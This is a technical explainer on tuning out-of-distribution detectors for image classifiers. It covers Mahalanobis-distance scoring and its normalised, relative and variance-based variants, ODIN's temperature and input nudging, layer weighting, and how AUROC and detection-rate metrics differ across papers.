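# Tuning out-of-distribution detectors with and without anomalous examples

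## What does an out-of-distribution detector do, and which parts of it need tuning?

An out-of-distribution detector is added to a trained machine-learning model to flag inputs that differ from the training data, so that people or software using the model do not rely on its output for those inputs. Researchers have developed such detectors mainly for image classifiers, where an unfamiliar input might be plain noise or a kind of object absent from the training set. Most detectors have settings that someone has to choose, which is easy only when examples of the unfamiliar inputs are available beforehand.

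### Confidence on unfamiliar inputs

A neural network processes an input in successive steps called layers, and the numbers a layer produces are its activations. In a classifier, the last layer produces one number per class, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to one. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network trained to separate cats from dogs. The network must still divide all of its probability between "cat" and "dog" when it is shown a photograph of an aeroplane, and the split need not be even. It has learned only features that distinguish cats from dogs, so if the aeroplane happens to share some of the dog features, the output may be "dog" with near certainty.

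*Generalized ODIN* (Hsu, Shen and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier's output as an implicit conditional probability, the probability of a class given that the input is normal, meaning it comes from the training distribution.

p(class | normal, x) = p(class and normal | x) / p(normal | x)

Suppose that for some unfamiliar input x, the numerator is 0.09 and the denominator is 0.1. Both are low, as they should be, but the classifier outputs only their quotient, which is 0.9.

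Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a stronger result for networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and set negative ones to zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region every class's number is a linear function of the input plus a constant. When almost any input is multiplied by a larger and larger factor, it eventually stays within one region, where one class's number outgrows the others and the probability of that class approaches 1. The theorem does not apply directly to images, because the proof needs inputs that can grow without limit and pixel values cannot, but the measurements also show high confidence on unfamiliar images. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs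 in ten classes, gave its top class a mean probability of 0.949 on its own test images, 0.800 on photographs of house numbers and 0.825 on smoothed noise. The unfamiliar images got lower values on average, but most users would still read 0.8 as a confident answer.

### From a score to an alarm

Some methods retrain the network to make it less confident on unfamiliar inputs. A post-hoc detector instead computes an anomaly score S(x) from the trained network without changing it, and flags the input x if S(x) ≥ λ, where λ is the threshold. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes detectors in this form for a benchmark that covers 40 methods.

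The easiest score to compute is one minus the top softmax probability. It gives a low anomaly score to any input the model classifies confidently, even an unfamiliar one. *CORE* (2026) treats this as a weakness of every score computed from the outputs alone. Other scores compare the activations of an inner layer with statistics of the training data. One of these, the Mahalanobis distance, is the distance from a class mean, measured in units of the data's spread in each direction.

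Every layer has activations, so one input can have a separate layer score at each of them. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, multiply each layer score by a layer weight α and add up the results:

S(x) = α₁S₁(x) + α₂S₂(x) + … + α_L S_L(x)

They looked beyond the final layer because scores from earlier layers often did better in their tests with a CIFAR-10 network. This happened, for instance, when the unfamiliar images came from LSUN, a collection of scene photographs.

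### Kinds of anomaly

A normal, or in-distribution, input comes from the same distribution as the training data, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, or anomaly, comes from a different one. Near anomalies resemble the training data, while far ones do not. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Zhang and colleagues count photographs of other objects as near, and digits, textures and scenes as far. ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, has a thousand varied classes, so they could not separate near from far by subject matter there. They instead sorted the test sets by how well existing detectors did on them, so "near" on that benchmark means little more than "difficult".

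Out-of-distribution inputs can also be classified by what has changed. In semantic shift, the input belongs to a class that is missing from the training data. In non-semantic shift, which many papers call covariate shift, the class is familiar but its form is new, as in a cartoon or sketch of a dog. In practice, this distinction overlaps with the one between near and far test sets. In *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, near test sets differ from the training data only in their classes, while far ones also differ visibly in style.

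Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag the sketch. It comes from a different distribution, so it is an anomaly by the definition above. But a good classifier ought to recognise a sketched dog, and Zhang and colleagues treat such images as normal inputs in their "full-spectrum" tests, so flagging one counts as an error. Results from two papers are comparable only if both papers classify such images the same way.

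### What has to be fitted

A detector of the kind that Lee and colleagues built contains three sorts of fitted quantity, and they call for different data.

| Fitted quantity | Examples | Data usually used |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics of normal data | Class means and covariances of the activations | Training data with class labels |
| Layer weights and other settings | The α's; which layers to include; the size of a preliminary change to the input | Normal inputs and anomalies |
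| Threshold | λ | Normal inputs held out from training |

The statistics describe normal data, so normal data are enough to estimate them. They are also enough to set the threshold, λ. If we run the detector on 1,000 normal inputs that weren't used in training and set λ to the 50th highest score, about 5% of later normal inputs will raise a false alarm, whatever the anomalies look like. This procedure doesn't control how many anomalies will score below λ and be missed. Setting the false-alarm rate doesn't require anomalies, but they can also be used to choose the threshold. In *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019) choose the value that best separates normal inputs from a set of outliers.

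Layer weights are harder to tune. A weight should reflect how much anomalies stand out at its layer, but normal data show only how large each layer's score usually is and how much it varies. Lee and colleagues therefore fitted their weights on a mixture of normal and anomalous images.

A one-dimensional example from Li and colleagues shows how knowledge of the anomalies can help. Normal inputs are drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and anomalies from the same curve moved to mean 2. The anomaly score is the distance from some centre μ. With only normal data, the natural choice is μ = 0, the true mean, and a random anomaly then scores higher than a random normal input 85.5% of the time (the percentages follow from the two curves). Moving the centre far to the left raises this to 92.1%, because scores then increase to the right, where the anomalies lie. Normal data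 alone can't show that this is the better choice, because if the anomalies lay around −2 instead, the far-left centre would rank them correctly only 7.9% of the time, while μ = 0 would still achieve 85.5%.

Researchers usually use anomalies to choose a detector's settings, but some have chosen them without anomalies. Lee and colleagues' detector slightly changes an input's pixels before scoring it, to make the input look more normal. This tends to widen the gap between normal inputs and anomalies. Lee and colleagues used anomalies to choose the size of the change. Hsu and colleagues tried six sizes on normal images alone and kept the one that made those images look most normal. They also ran the Mahalanobis detector with equal layer weights as a baseline without anomalies.

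These choices correspond to different kinds of tuning. Supervised tuning fits weights or settings on a tuning set of examples labelled normal or anomalous, which must stay separate from the test data. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues take their tuning anomalies from 20 classes of Tiny ImageNet, another photograph collection, and keep those classes out of the test. Tuning on artificial anomalies follows the same procedure but uses substitutes for real anomalies. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (Mondal, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compares three kinds: images of random noise, normal images with a small pixel change computed to increase the network's error, and whole training classes withheld while training variants of the network. Unsupervised tuning fits weights or settings on normal data alone.

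"Unsupervised" here means without anomalies. An unsupervised method can still use class labels, which are needed to compute the mean of each class. Withheld classes are a borderline case. Mondal and colleagues rightly describe the method as needing no extra data, because the withheld images all come from the training set. But these images are labeled "anomalous" during tuning, so the method belongs with those that use artificial anomalies.

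### Two measures of success, and two conventions

Suppose a detector gives five normal inputs scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7, and five anomalies scores of 5, 6, 8, 9 and 10.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random anomaly scores as more anomalous than a random normal input, and calculating it requires no threshold. Five anomalies and five normal inputs make 25 pairs. The anomalies scoring 8, 9 and 10 each outscore all five normal inputs, and those scoring 5 and 6 each outscore four, so 23 of the 25 pairs are ranked correctly and the AUROC is 92%. Random scores would give 50%.

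The detection rate at 5% false alarms is the share of anomalies caught when the threshold wrongly flags 5% of normal inputs. With only five normal inputs, a single false alarm is 20%, so the threshold has to lie above 7. The detector then catches the anomalies that score 8, 9 and 10, a detection rate of 60%. On a test set with 9,000 normal images, 5% would be 450 false alarms.

The two measures can differ widely. If the normal score of 7 were 11 instead, the AUROC would drop to 80% and the detection rate to zero, because a threshold above 11 catches nothing. Real detectors show milder versions of this. When Lee and colleagues used the top softmax probability to pick out house numbers from CIFAR-10 images, the AUROC was 89.9% and the detection rate 32.5%. The detection rate would be more informative to someone who has to act on the alarms.

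Papers report the detection rate under several names, whose meaning depends on whether normal inputs or anomalies count as "positive". Lee and colleagues treat normal inputs as positive and report "TNR at 95% TPR", the true negative rate at a 95% true positive rate, which is the detection rate at 5% false alarms. Li and colleagues also treat normal inputs as positive, but they report the complement of the detection rate, "FPR@95", which is the share of anomalies that pass as normal. They tested output-based scores on 14 ImageNet models and found an average FPR@95 above 60%, so the detection rate averaged less than 40%.

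Zhang and colleagues treat anomalies as positive. Their FPR@95 is the share of normal inputs flagged when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of anomalies. On the original ten scores, catching 95% of five anomalies means catching all of them, so the threshold falls to 5. The detector then flags one of the five normal inputs, the one at 7, which gives 20%. Under the other convention the same scores give 40%, because the anomalies at 5 and 6 are missed. Converting one figure into the other requires the underlying scores. The AUROC is the same under both conventions.

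### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

An out-of-distribution detector checks whether an input is unfamiliar, but users usually care whether the model's answer is correct. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) describes two problems that result. A model may label an unfamiliar input correctly, and a good detector will still reject it, which makes the model less useful. The model may also misclassify an input that closely resembles its training data, and the detector will let the error through, which can be dangerous. If every anomaly belongs to a new class, the first problem cannot occur, because none of the model's labels is right for an anomaly, but the second still can.

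*Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) compares the ideal rejection rules for catching errors and catching anomalies. The rule for errors rejects an input when its highest class probability is low, while the rule for anomalies rejects it when the ratio p(x | normal) / p(x | anomalous) is small. An image halfway between two familiar classes can have a low top probability and still be typical of the training distribution. ImageNet contains many photographs that fit several labels, and Li, Lu and colleagues found that output-based scores barely separated these from anomalies, with an AUROC of about 60%.

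In practice the categories overlap, so a detector does catch some errors. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, every detector tested in *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy* (2024) separated anomalies from correctly classified normal images much better than from misclassified ones, so misclassified images tend to get high anomaly scores too. It would be unwise to rely on this side effect, because the detection methods examined in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* often made errors harder to spot than the plain softmax probability did.

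Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, propose using one score for whether the input is normal and another for whether the predicted label is right, each with its own threshold. The system accepts an answer only if it passes both. They illustrate the need for separate scores with two networks trained on CIFAR-100, a hundred-class relative of CIFAR-10, one in the ordinary way and the other with CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another. The CutMix network was slightly more accurate and better at detecting handwritten digits as anomalies, but its confidence was a poorer guide to its own errors, and the ordinary network did better on measures that combine both tasks. Across their wider tests, a separate anomaly score clearly improved the combined result for far anomalies but only marginally for near ones.

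## How does Mahalanobis-distance scoring work without anomalous examples?

Mahalanobis-distance scoring summarises the training data at one layer by the location and spread of each class. An input's score is its distance from the nearest class. Computing the score requires class labels but no anomalous examples.

### The score at one layer

Let φ(x) be the list of activations that input x produces at the chosen layer. Researchers also call these activations features, and most now take them from the last layer before the class outputs. Averaging the features of the N_c training inputs in class c gives the class mean:

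μ_c = (1/N_c) Σ φ(x_i), over all training inputs i in class c

Subtracting the class mean from each training input's features leaves a deviation. The deviations of all N training inputs together give one covariance matrix V, which contains the variance of each feature and shows how the features vary together:

V = (1/N) Σ (φ(x_i) − μ_c(i)) (φ(x_i) − μ_c(i))ᵀ, where c(i) is the class of input i

The squared Mahalanobis distance from x to class c is

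d_c(x) = (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ V⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

and the anomaly score is the smallest of these distances, S(x) = min_c d_c(x). The inverse matrix V⁻¹ divides each squared deviation by the variance in its direction. A deviation therefore counts for little where normal inputs vary a lot, and for much where they hardly vary.

Suppose a layer has two features and the network has two classes, with means (0, 0) and (6, 0). The shared covariance is diag(4, 0.25), so members of a class have a standard deviation of 2 in the first feature and 0.5 in the second. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) both lie 2 units from the first mean in ordinary distance, but their squared Mahalanobis distances from it are 2²/4 = 1 and 2²/0.25 = 16. Their squared distances from the second mean are larger, at 4 and 25, so the scores are the distances from the first, 1 and 16. If each class followed a two-dimensional bell curve, about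 5% of its members would have a squared distance above 6 from its mean. A threshold of 6 would flag (0, 2) and accept (2, 0).

### The link with softmax classifiers

Lee and colleagues justified the score through Gaussian discriminant analysis, a classical method that models each class as a Gaussian (a bell curve, here in many dimensions) and then applies Bayes' rule. If all classes share the covariance V, and class c makes up a fraction π_c of the data, Bayes' rule gives

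p(c | x) = π_c exp(−d_c(x)/2) / Σ_k π_k exp(−d_k(x)/2)

Multiplying out d_c(x) produces three terms:

d_c(x) = φᵀV⁻¹φ − 2μ_cᵀV⁻¹φ + μ_cᵀV⁻¹μ_c

The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels from the fraction. Each exponent is then a linear function of the features plus a constant, which is what the last layer of a softmax classifier computes. Gaussian classes with a shared covariance therefore lead to a softmax classifier.

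The term that cancels is useful for detection. In the two-class example, the second feature appears only in that term, so it doesn't affect the class probabilities. If the classes are equally common, the classifier gives the first class a probability of 82% at (2, 0) and 99% at (0, 2), and it would still give 99% at (0, 200). The top softmax probability ranks (2, 0) and (0, 2) in the opposite order to the Mahalanobis score.

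The argument doesn't work in reverse, because a softmax classifier can fit just as well when the classes are not Gaussian. If the second feature followed a non-Gaussian distribution, independent of the first feature and the same in both classes, the class probabilities would not change. Lee and colleagues therefore claim only that the features "might also follow" Gaussian distributions. In support, they report that assigning each test image to the nearest class by Mahalanobis distance was about as accurate as the softmax classifier. This is weak evidence, because classification depends only on differences between the d_c, and the same term cancels when they are subtracted.

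Detection results are a more direct test. With the CIFAR-10 network, the single-layer score detected 54.5% of house-number images, compared with 32.5% for the top softmax probability. The full detector caught 96.4%, but Lee and colleagues had chosen its settings using other images from the same house-number collection.

### Estimating the covariance

A covariance matrix for 1,024 features has 524,800 distinct entries, all of which have to be estimated from the training data. If there are too few training inputs, the estimated matrix has no inverse and the distance is undefined. This is one practical reason for sharing a single matrix among all classes. Lee and colleagues' CIFAR-100 network has 512 features and only 500 training images per class, which is too few for an invertible matrix for each class, but the full set of 50,000 images is enough for a shared one.

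Even an invertible covariance estimate can give misleading distances. The score divides by the variance in each direction, and with limited data the smallest variances tend to be underestimated. A deviation of 0.1 in a direction with an estimated variance of 0.0001 adds 100 to the squared distance. The usual remedy is to add a small constant to the variance in every direction. *MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) adds 0.001, which would reduce that contribution from 100 to about 9. The constant has to be chosen, and a suitable value depends on the scale of the features.

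Lee and colleagues also trained networks on smaller portions of CIFAR-10. Their detector kept a high AUROC with few training images, while the AUROC of the top softmax probability fell. Because the smaller training sets changed both the network and the covariance estimate, this test doesn't isolate the effect of estimation error.

### Features of varying length

The Gaussian assumption fails more clearly on some networks than on others. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) compared two ImageNet classifiers, SwinV2-B and a vision transformer (ViT), using anomalies from NINCO, a collection of photographs checked to exclude ImageNet classes. SwinV2-B was more accurate at classification (87.1% against 84.5%), but at a 5% false-alarm rate, the Mahalanobis score caught only 41.8% of anomalies with SwinV2-B, compared with 68.7% with the ViT.

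Müller and Hein attribute the difference to the length of the feature vector, √(φ₁² + φ₂² + …). In a Gaussian with about a thousand dimensions, nearly all vectors from one class should have similar lengths. The ViT's features roughly fit this pattern. SwinV2-B's feature lengths varied far more than expected under a Gaussian, both within and between classes, and some were extreme.

The length of the feature vector affects the score because the distance is quadratic. In any direction where the class means are close to zero, doubling the vector quadruples that direction's contribution. With SwinV2-B, inputs with longer vectors got higher anomaly scores, whether or not they were normal. Müller and Hein then rescaled the anomalies' features. Lengthening them made the anomalies easier to detect and shortening them made detection harder, so length was a cause of the errors.

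This explains why the Mahalanobis score often wrongly accepts plain black or single-colour images, which are very unlike ImageNet photographs. These images activate the network weakly and so produce short feature vectors.

Classes can also differ in how widely they spread, which a shared covariance can't represent. Suppose two equally common classes have variances of 1 and 9 in some direction, so the shared variance is 5. An anomaly 3 units from the tight class's mean is three standard deviations away for that class, but it scores 3²/5 = 1.8. A normal member of the wide class, 6 units from its mean, is two standard deviations away and scores 6²/5 = 7.2. The detector would therefore rank the normal input as more anomalous than the anomaly.

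Müller and Hein's repair, Mahalanobis++, divides each feature vector by its length before doing anything else:

φ̂(x) = φ(x) / ‖φ(x)‖

The class means, the covariance and the test scores are all computed from φ̂, the feature vector scaled to length 1. This normalisation has no setting to choose and needs no anomalous examples. With SwinV2-B, it raised the detection rate on NINCO from 41.8% to 68.7%, the same as the ViT's. It also made the class spreads more alike. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the wrongly flagged images came from 634 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes before normalisation and 728 after. With a perfect fit, they would come from nearly all the classes.

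Across 44 ImageNet networks and five collections of anomalies, normalisation raised the average detection rate from 57.5% to 65.1%. Müller and Hein also ran 17 tests on simple synthetic images, counting a test as failed if more than 10% of the images passed as normal. On the three networks they highlight, the plain score failed 5 to 14 of these tests, and the normalised score failed none.

Normalisation discards the length of feature vectors, so two vectors that point in the same direction become identical even if one is ten times longer. Three of the 44 networks did worse with normalisation. Two of these were ViTs trained with a particular mix of image augmentation and regularisation, and their feature lengths were not a problem to begin with.

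Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, make the amount of normalisation adjustable:

φ_β(x) = φ(x) / ‖φ(x)‖^β

Setting β = 0 leaves the features unchanged, and β = 1 gives Mahalanobis++. The best value varied widely with the network and the anomalies, and was sometimes negative. To choose β without anomalies, Janiak and colleagues compute two quantities from normal data. The local intrinsic dimension m estimates the number of directions in which the features vary around a typical input. The slope s describes how quickly the variances within classes fall from the widest direction to the narrowest. The researchers plot m·|s| for each β on a grid from −2 to 2 and pick the β at the most pronounced peak or trough inside the grid.

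On 12 networks, the average FPR@95 (lower is better) was 37.2% for plain features, 36.0% for normalised ones and 35.3% with the chosen β. The rule beat full normalisation on nine of the networks. Most of its average advantage over full normalisation came from two ViTs that full normalisation had made worse. The rule did about as well as plain features on these two, so its main benefit is to avoid normalising where that does harm.

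The reason for the rule is less clear than the result. Across networks, a lower m·|s| correlated with better detection, but within one network the rule often selects the β with the highest m·|s|. Janiak and colleagues point out that the pattern across networks need not hold within one. They offer a partial explanation based on how much the scores of normal inputs vary, which rises with β in some networks and falls in others.

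### Near anomalies that differ in few directions

Near anomalies cause trouble even when the features really are Gaussian. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, broke the squared distance into separate directions. If V has variances λ₁, λ₂, … along its principal directions, and l₁, l₂, … are the input's deviations along them, then

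d_c(x) = l₁²/λ₁ + l₂²/λ₂ + …

With CIFAR-100 as the normal data and CIFAR-10 as the anomalies, the anomalies stood out only in the 120 directions of largest variance. They deviated about as much as normal inputs did in the remaining directions, which were numerous enough to make up a large part of the total distance.

A simulation by Ren and colleagues shows how much this can dilute a strong signal. They used 1,024 independent features with a standard deviation of 0.25. In the first feature, two normal classes had means of −1 and 1, and the anomalies were centred on −3 and 3. The other 1,023 features had the same distribution for normal and anomalous inputs. An anomaly lies eight standard deviations from its nearest class in the first feature, which adds 64 to its squared distance, and that feature alone would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. But the other features add about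 1,023 to every input's squared distance, with a standard deviation of about 45. These figures imply an AUROC of about 83%, and Ren and colleagues measured 83.1%.

Their repair, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts a second distance:

S_rel(x) = min_c d_c(x) − d₀(x)

Here d₀ is the squared distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training features, regardless of class. In the 1,023 uninformative features, this overall Gaussian is nearly the same as the class Gaussian, so their contributions cancel. In the first feature, the variance within a class is 0.0625, but the overall variance is 1.0625 because it includes the gap between the classes. An anomaly at 3 has a squared distance of 64 from its nearest class and 8.5 from the overall Gaussian, so its score is about 55. Normal inputs score near zero, and the AUROC in the simulation was 100%.

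On real data the gains were smaller and depended on the network. For networks trained from scratch, the relative score raised the AUROC from 74.9% to 81.0% with CIFAR-100 as normal and CIFAR-10 as anomalous, and from 53.1% to 69.0% on a benchmark of bacterial DNA, where the anomalies are types of bacteria absent from the training data. The plain score did worse than the top softmax probability in both tests. But with a ViT already trained on a large image collection and then trained further on CIFAR-100, the plain score reached 94.4% and the relative score 93.1%. Ren and colleagues suggest that this further training removes most of the uninformative variation, leaving little for the relative score to subtract.

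The subtraction can also make the relative score miss anomalies. Suppose an input in the simulation looked normal in the first feature but lay eight standard deviations out in one of the others. The plain score would rise by 64, but the relative score would hardly change because d₀ would rise by the same amount. Müller and Hein's results for ConvNeXtV2-B, another ImageNet classifier, fit this pattern. The relative score detected more of the near anomalies in NINCO than the plain score (71.9% against 69.7%) but fewer images of textures (66.8% against 69.6%). But with SwinV2-B, the relative score did better on both.

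Another approach is to keep only some of the directions. Ren and colleagues tried every possible number of high-variance directions on the CIFAR-100 test. The best choice, 76, gave an AUROC of 79.7%, slightly below that of the relative distance, and finding it required the anomalies. A rule learned on one network may also fail on another. For example, Janiak and colleagues found a ViT for which detection relied mostly on the low-variance directions.

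*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) reports that the plain score performed poorly on near anomalies with ResNet-18, a small image network, averaging 68.8% AUROC over four tests. Adjusting the covariance raised the average to 79.8%.

### Using the distances to the other classes

The scores so far use the distance to the nearest class and discard the rest. Kim and Yoon noticed that a normal input usually lies close to one class mean and far from all the others, while an anomaly tends to have no class that stands out as close. The distances d_c therefore vary more from class to class for normal inputs. MahaVar subtracts this variance from the Mahalanobis++ score:

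S(x) = min_c d_c(x) − α · Var_c[d_c(x)]

Two inputs to a ten-class network, one normal and one anomalous, might each be at a squared distance of 40 from the nearest class. If the other nine squared distances are all 100 for the normal input and all 70 for the anomaly, the nearest distance doesn't separate them, but the variance of the ten distances is 324 for the normal input and 81 for the anomaly. Subtracting α = 0.05 times the variance from the nearest distance gives a score of 23.8 for the normal input and about 36 for the anomaly.

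Kim and Yoon derive the effect from neural collapse, a pattern in which long training draws the members of each class together and spaces the class means evenly. With 1,000 classes, their main theorem guarantees a higher variance for normal inputs only if an anomaly's normalised features are almost at right angles to every class mean (an inner product below about 0.03). Near anomalies may well break this condition because they resemble some class. Another result drops the condition but assumes that normal inputs vary only in directions spanned by the class means, which Kim and Yoon call an idealised limit.

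In their ImageNet tests, averaged over three networks, adding the variance term raised the AUROC from 87.8% to 88.6%. The variance alone reached 59.9%, so it is useful only as a supplement. The gain was about 1.2 points for the two networks with more features than classes and 0.3 points for a ViT with 768 features and 1,000 classes. Evenly spaced means for 1,000 classes need at least 999 dimensions, more than the ViT has, so its smaller gain agrees with the theory.

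Kim and Yoon used anomalous examples to tune MahaVar, choosing α by its AUROC on a validation set that contained them. For ImageNet, these examples came from OpenImage-O, which also supplies one of the five test sets. They also tried a version that uses a ratio and has no α. On ResNet-50, the only network they report for it, this version had an AUROC of 88.4%, against 88.2% for the tuned one. If that result holds on other networks, the variance term could be used without anomalous examples.

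### Comparison with other scores

Besides the top softmax probability, two other common scores work on an unchanged network. The energy score combines all the class outputs z_c before softmax:

S_energy(x) = −T · log Σ_c exp(z_c/T)

The energy score is low when at least one output is large. It keeps the overall level of the outputs, which softmax discards because it depends only on the differences between them. The temperature T is a constant, usually left at 1. The nearest-neighbour score is the distance from the input's normalised features to those of the k-th closest training input. It assumes no particular shape for the classes, but it requires storing and searching the training features.

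Müller and Hein ran all of these on the same networks, and so did Kim and Yoon. The table gives average detection rates, in per cent, at a 5% false-alarm rate. The first results column comes from Müller and Hein and the other three from Kim and Yoon. Both pairs set the threshold so that 95% of normal inputs pass, so their printed error rates convert directly to detection rates.

| Score | 44 ImageNet networks | 3 ImageNet networks | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
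|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 47.3 | 33.6 | 48.7 | 20.1 |
| Energy | 47.0 | 29.8 | 60.2 | 21.7 |
| Nearest neighbours | 51.1 | 36.9 | 54.3 | 21.3 |
| Mahalanobis | 57.5 | 37.1 | 33.5 | 9.3 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 58.2 | – | – | – |
| Mahalanobis++ | 65.1 | 52.6 | 50.4 | 29.7 |
| MahaVar | – | 55.3 | 54.4 | 32.0 |

On ImageNet, the plain Mahalanobis score is at best moderately ahead of the other scores, but the normalised version is clearly ahead. On CIFAR-10, the plain score comes last, and even the normalised version does worse than energy and nearest neighbours. Energy has the highest detection rate on CIFAR-10, but nearest neighbours have the highest AUROC, at 91.8% against 90.1% for energy.

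Averages hide large differences between networks. On a ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive method, which pulls images of the same class together, the plain Mahalanobis score caught 4.5% of anomalies, slightly fewer than the 5% that random flagging would have caught. Normalisation raised this to 55.5%. The energy score caught 59.9% with a ConvNeXt-B network first trained on a larger image collection, but only 9.1% with a version that lacked this earlier training. The score with the best average is also not the best in every case. With SwinV2-B, energy caught 52.2% of the anomalies in SSB-Hard, a collection of near anomalies, while Mahalanobis++ caught 38.0%.

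The plain Mahalanobis score also seems sensitive to how researchers implement it. Both papers tested a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 and found similar detection rates for the top softmax probability (19.4% and 20.1%). For the plain Mahalanobis score, however, Müller and Hein report 20.5% and Kim and Yoon report 9.3%. Differences in training or in the treatment of the covariance could explain the gap.

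Kim and Yoon add a constant of 0.001 to the covariance, which is large for normalised features. When every feature vector has length 1, the variances over all directions add up to at most 1. ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so the average variance is below 0.0005, less than half the constant. Adding such a large constant makes the Mahalanobis distance behave more like ordinary distance. In their tests, ordinary distance on normalised features achieved an AUROC of 87.4%, compared with 87.8% for Mahalanobis++. Much of the advantage in that column may therefore come from normalising the features, and little from the covariance.

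### Settings that remain

The top softmax probability has no settings to tune, but energy has the temperature T, nearest neighbours have k, and MahaVar has α. Kim and Yoon tuned all such settings on the validation sets of OpenOOD v1.5, which include anomalies, so their comparison doesn't show how well the tunable scores would do without any. On ImageNet, this makes the result for Mahalanobis++ more convincing, since it beat competitors that were tuned with anomalies. On CIFAR-10, the lead of nearest neighbours may be partly due to this tuning.

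Müller and Hein describe the Mahalanobis score as free of such settings, which is true of the formula, but users still have to decide how to stabilise the covariance and whether to normalise. The length of training also matters. When Ren and colleagues trained a network for the bacterial DNA benchmark, its test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7% between 50,000 and 500,000 steps, while the AUROC of the plain score fell from 66.2% to 53.1%. Someone with only normal data would have seen the classifier improve but not the detector get worse. The relative score improved along with the accuracy and then levelled off.

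The method also involves choosing a layer. All the results in the table come from the last layer before the class outputs, although Lee and colleagues often got better scores from earlier layers.

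## How are scores from several layers combined when labelled anomalies exist?

Labelled anomalies make it possible to weight each layer's score by how useful it is. Lee and colleagues' detector computes a Mahalanobis score at the end of each block, or group of consecutive layers, in the network. Before computing each score, it moves the input slightly closer to the nearest class. The layer weights come from a logistic regression on normal and anomalous images.

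### From activations to layer scores

Lee and colleagues tested two kinds of image network, DenseNet and ResNet, which arrange a layer's activations in channels. A channel is a grid that shows how strongly one learned pattern is present at each position in the image. Average pooling replaces each grid with its mean, which reduces a layer with 64 channels of 32 × 32 positions from 65,536 activations to 64 features.

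Lee and colleagues pool the activations to save computation, but pooling also makes the covariance possible to estimate. Without pooling, there would be 65,536 features and only 50,000 training images, so the covariance matrix would have no inverse. However, pooling discards where in the image a pattern occurred.

Let d_ℓ,c(x) be the squared Mahalanobis distance from input x to class c, computed from the pooled features at layer ℓ. The detector finds the nearest class, ĉ, and nudges the input towards it:

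x̂_ℓ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ d_ℓ,ĉ(x))

The gradient ∇ₓd lists how quickly the distance changes with each pixel value. Because the formula uses only the gradient's sign, every pixel moves up or down by the same small amount ε, whichever reduces the distance. The layer score is the smallest distance after the nudge:

S_ℓ(x) = min_c d_ℓ,c(x̂_ℓ)

Lee and colleagues give the score the opposite sign, as a measure of confidence that the input is normal, so their nudge raises the score. The detector computes a separate nudge for each layer, so combining five layers means running five altered copies of the image through the network.

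Nudging lowers nearly every input's anomaly score, so it helps only if the scores of normal inputs fall further. For a small step,

d(x̂) ≈ d(x) − ε · ‖∇ₓd(x)‖₁

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values. Suppose a normal image and an anomaly both score 100, and this sum is 20,000 for the normal image and 8,000 for the anomaly. A step of ε = 0.0014 lowers the normal image's score to 72 but the anomaly's only to about 89. With a much larger step, the approximation no longer holds and the benefit can disappear.

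### ODIN's temperature and step size

The idea of nudging the input comes from ODIN, an earlier detector. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, applied it to the top softmax probability, after dividing the class outputs z_c by a temperature T:

p_c(x) = exp(z_c/T) / Σ_k exp(z_k/T)

A high temperature can correct the ranking of two images. Suppose a ten-class network gives a photograph of a dog an output of 10 for "dog", 9 for "cat" and 0 for the other eight classes. An anomaly gets 6 for one class and 2 for the other nine. At T = 1, the top probability is 73% for the dog and 86% for the anomaly, so the anomaly looks more normal. At a high temperature, the ranking depends almost entirely on the average gap between the top output and the others. This gap is 9 for the dog and 4 for the anomaly, so the dog looks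 more normal. Liang and colleagues found that their networks' outputs tended to be more spread out for normal images. This is probably because some classes resemble each other and others don't.

At T = 1,000, all ten probabilities in this example are within 0.1 percentage points of 10%, so they are useful only for ranking inputs. Matching a classifier's probabilities to its accuracy requires a much lower temperature, as *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes.

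ODIN's nudge raises the top probability. Liang and colleagues found that this separates normal images from anomalies because the gradient was usually larger for normal images, even among images with the same softmax score.

Liang and colleagues used anomalies to choose ODIN's temperature and step size. For each anomaly collection, they held out 1,000 images, tried ten temperatures from 1 to 1,000 and 21 step sizes from 0 to 0.004, and kept the combination with the highest detection rate at 5% false alarms. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN detected 95.7% of cropped Tiny ImageNet images, compared with 65.3% for the plain softmax probability.

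Performance levelled off at temperatures above about 100, and 1,000 was the best value in most cases, so Hsu and colleagues fixed the temperature there. The best step size varied more. For the CIFAR-10 DenseNet, it was 0.0014 with six of the seven anomaly collections and zero with the seventh, cropped scenes from LSUN. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, the best step size with the same cropped scenes was 0.0038, the largest of all.

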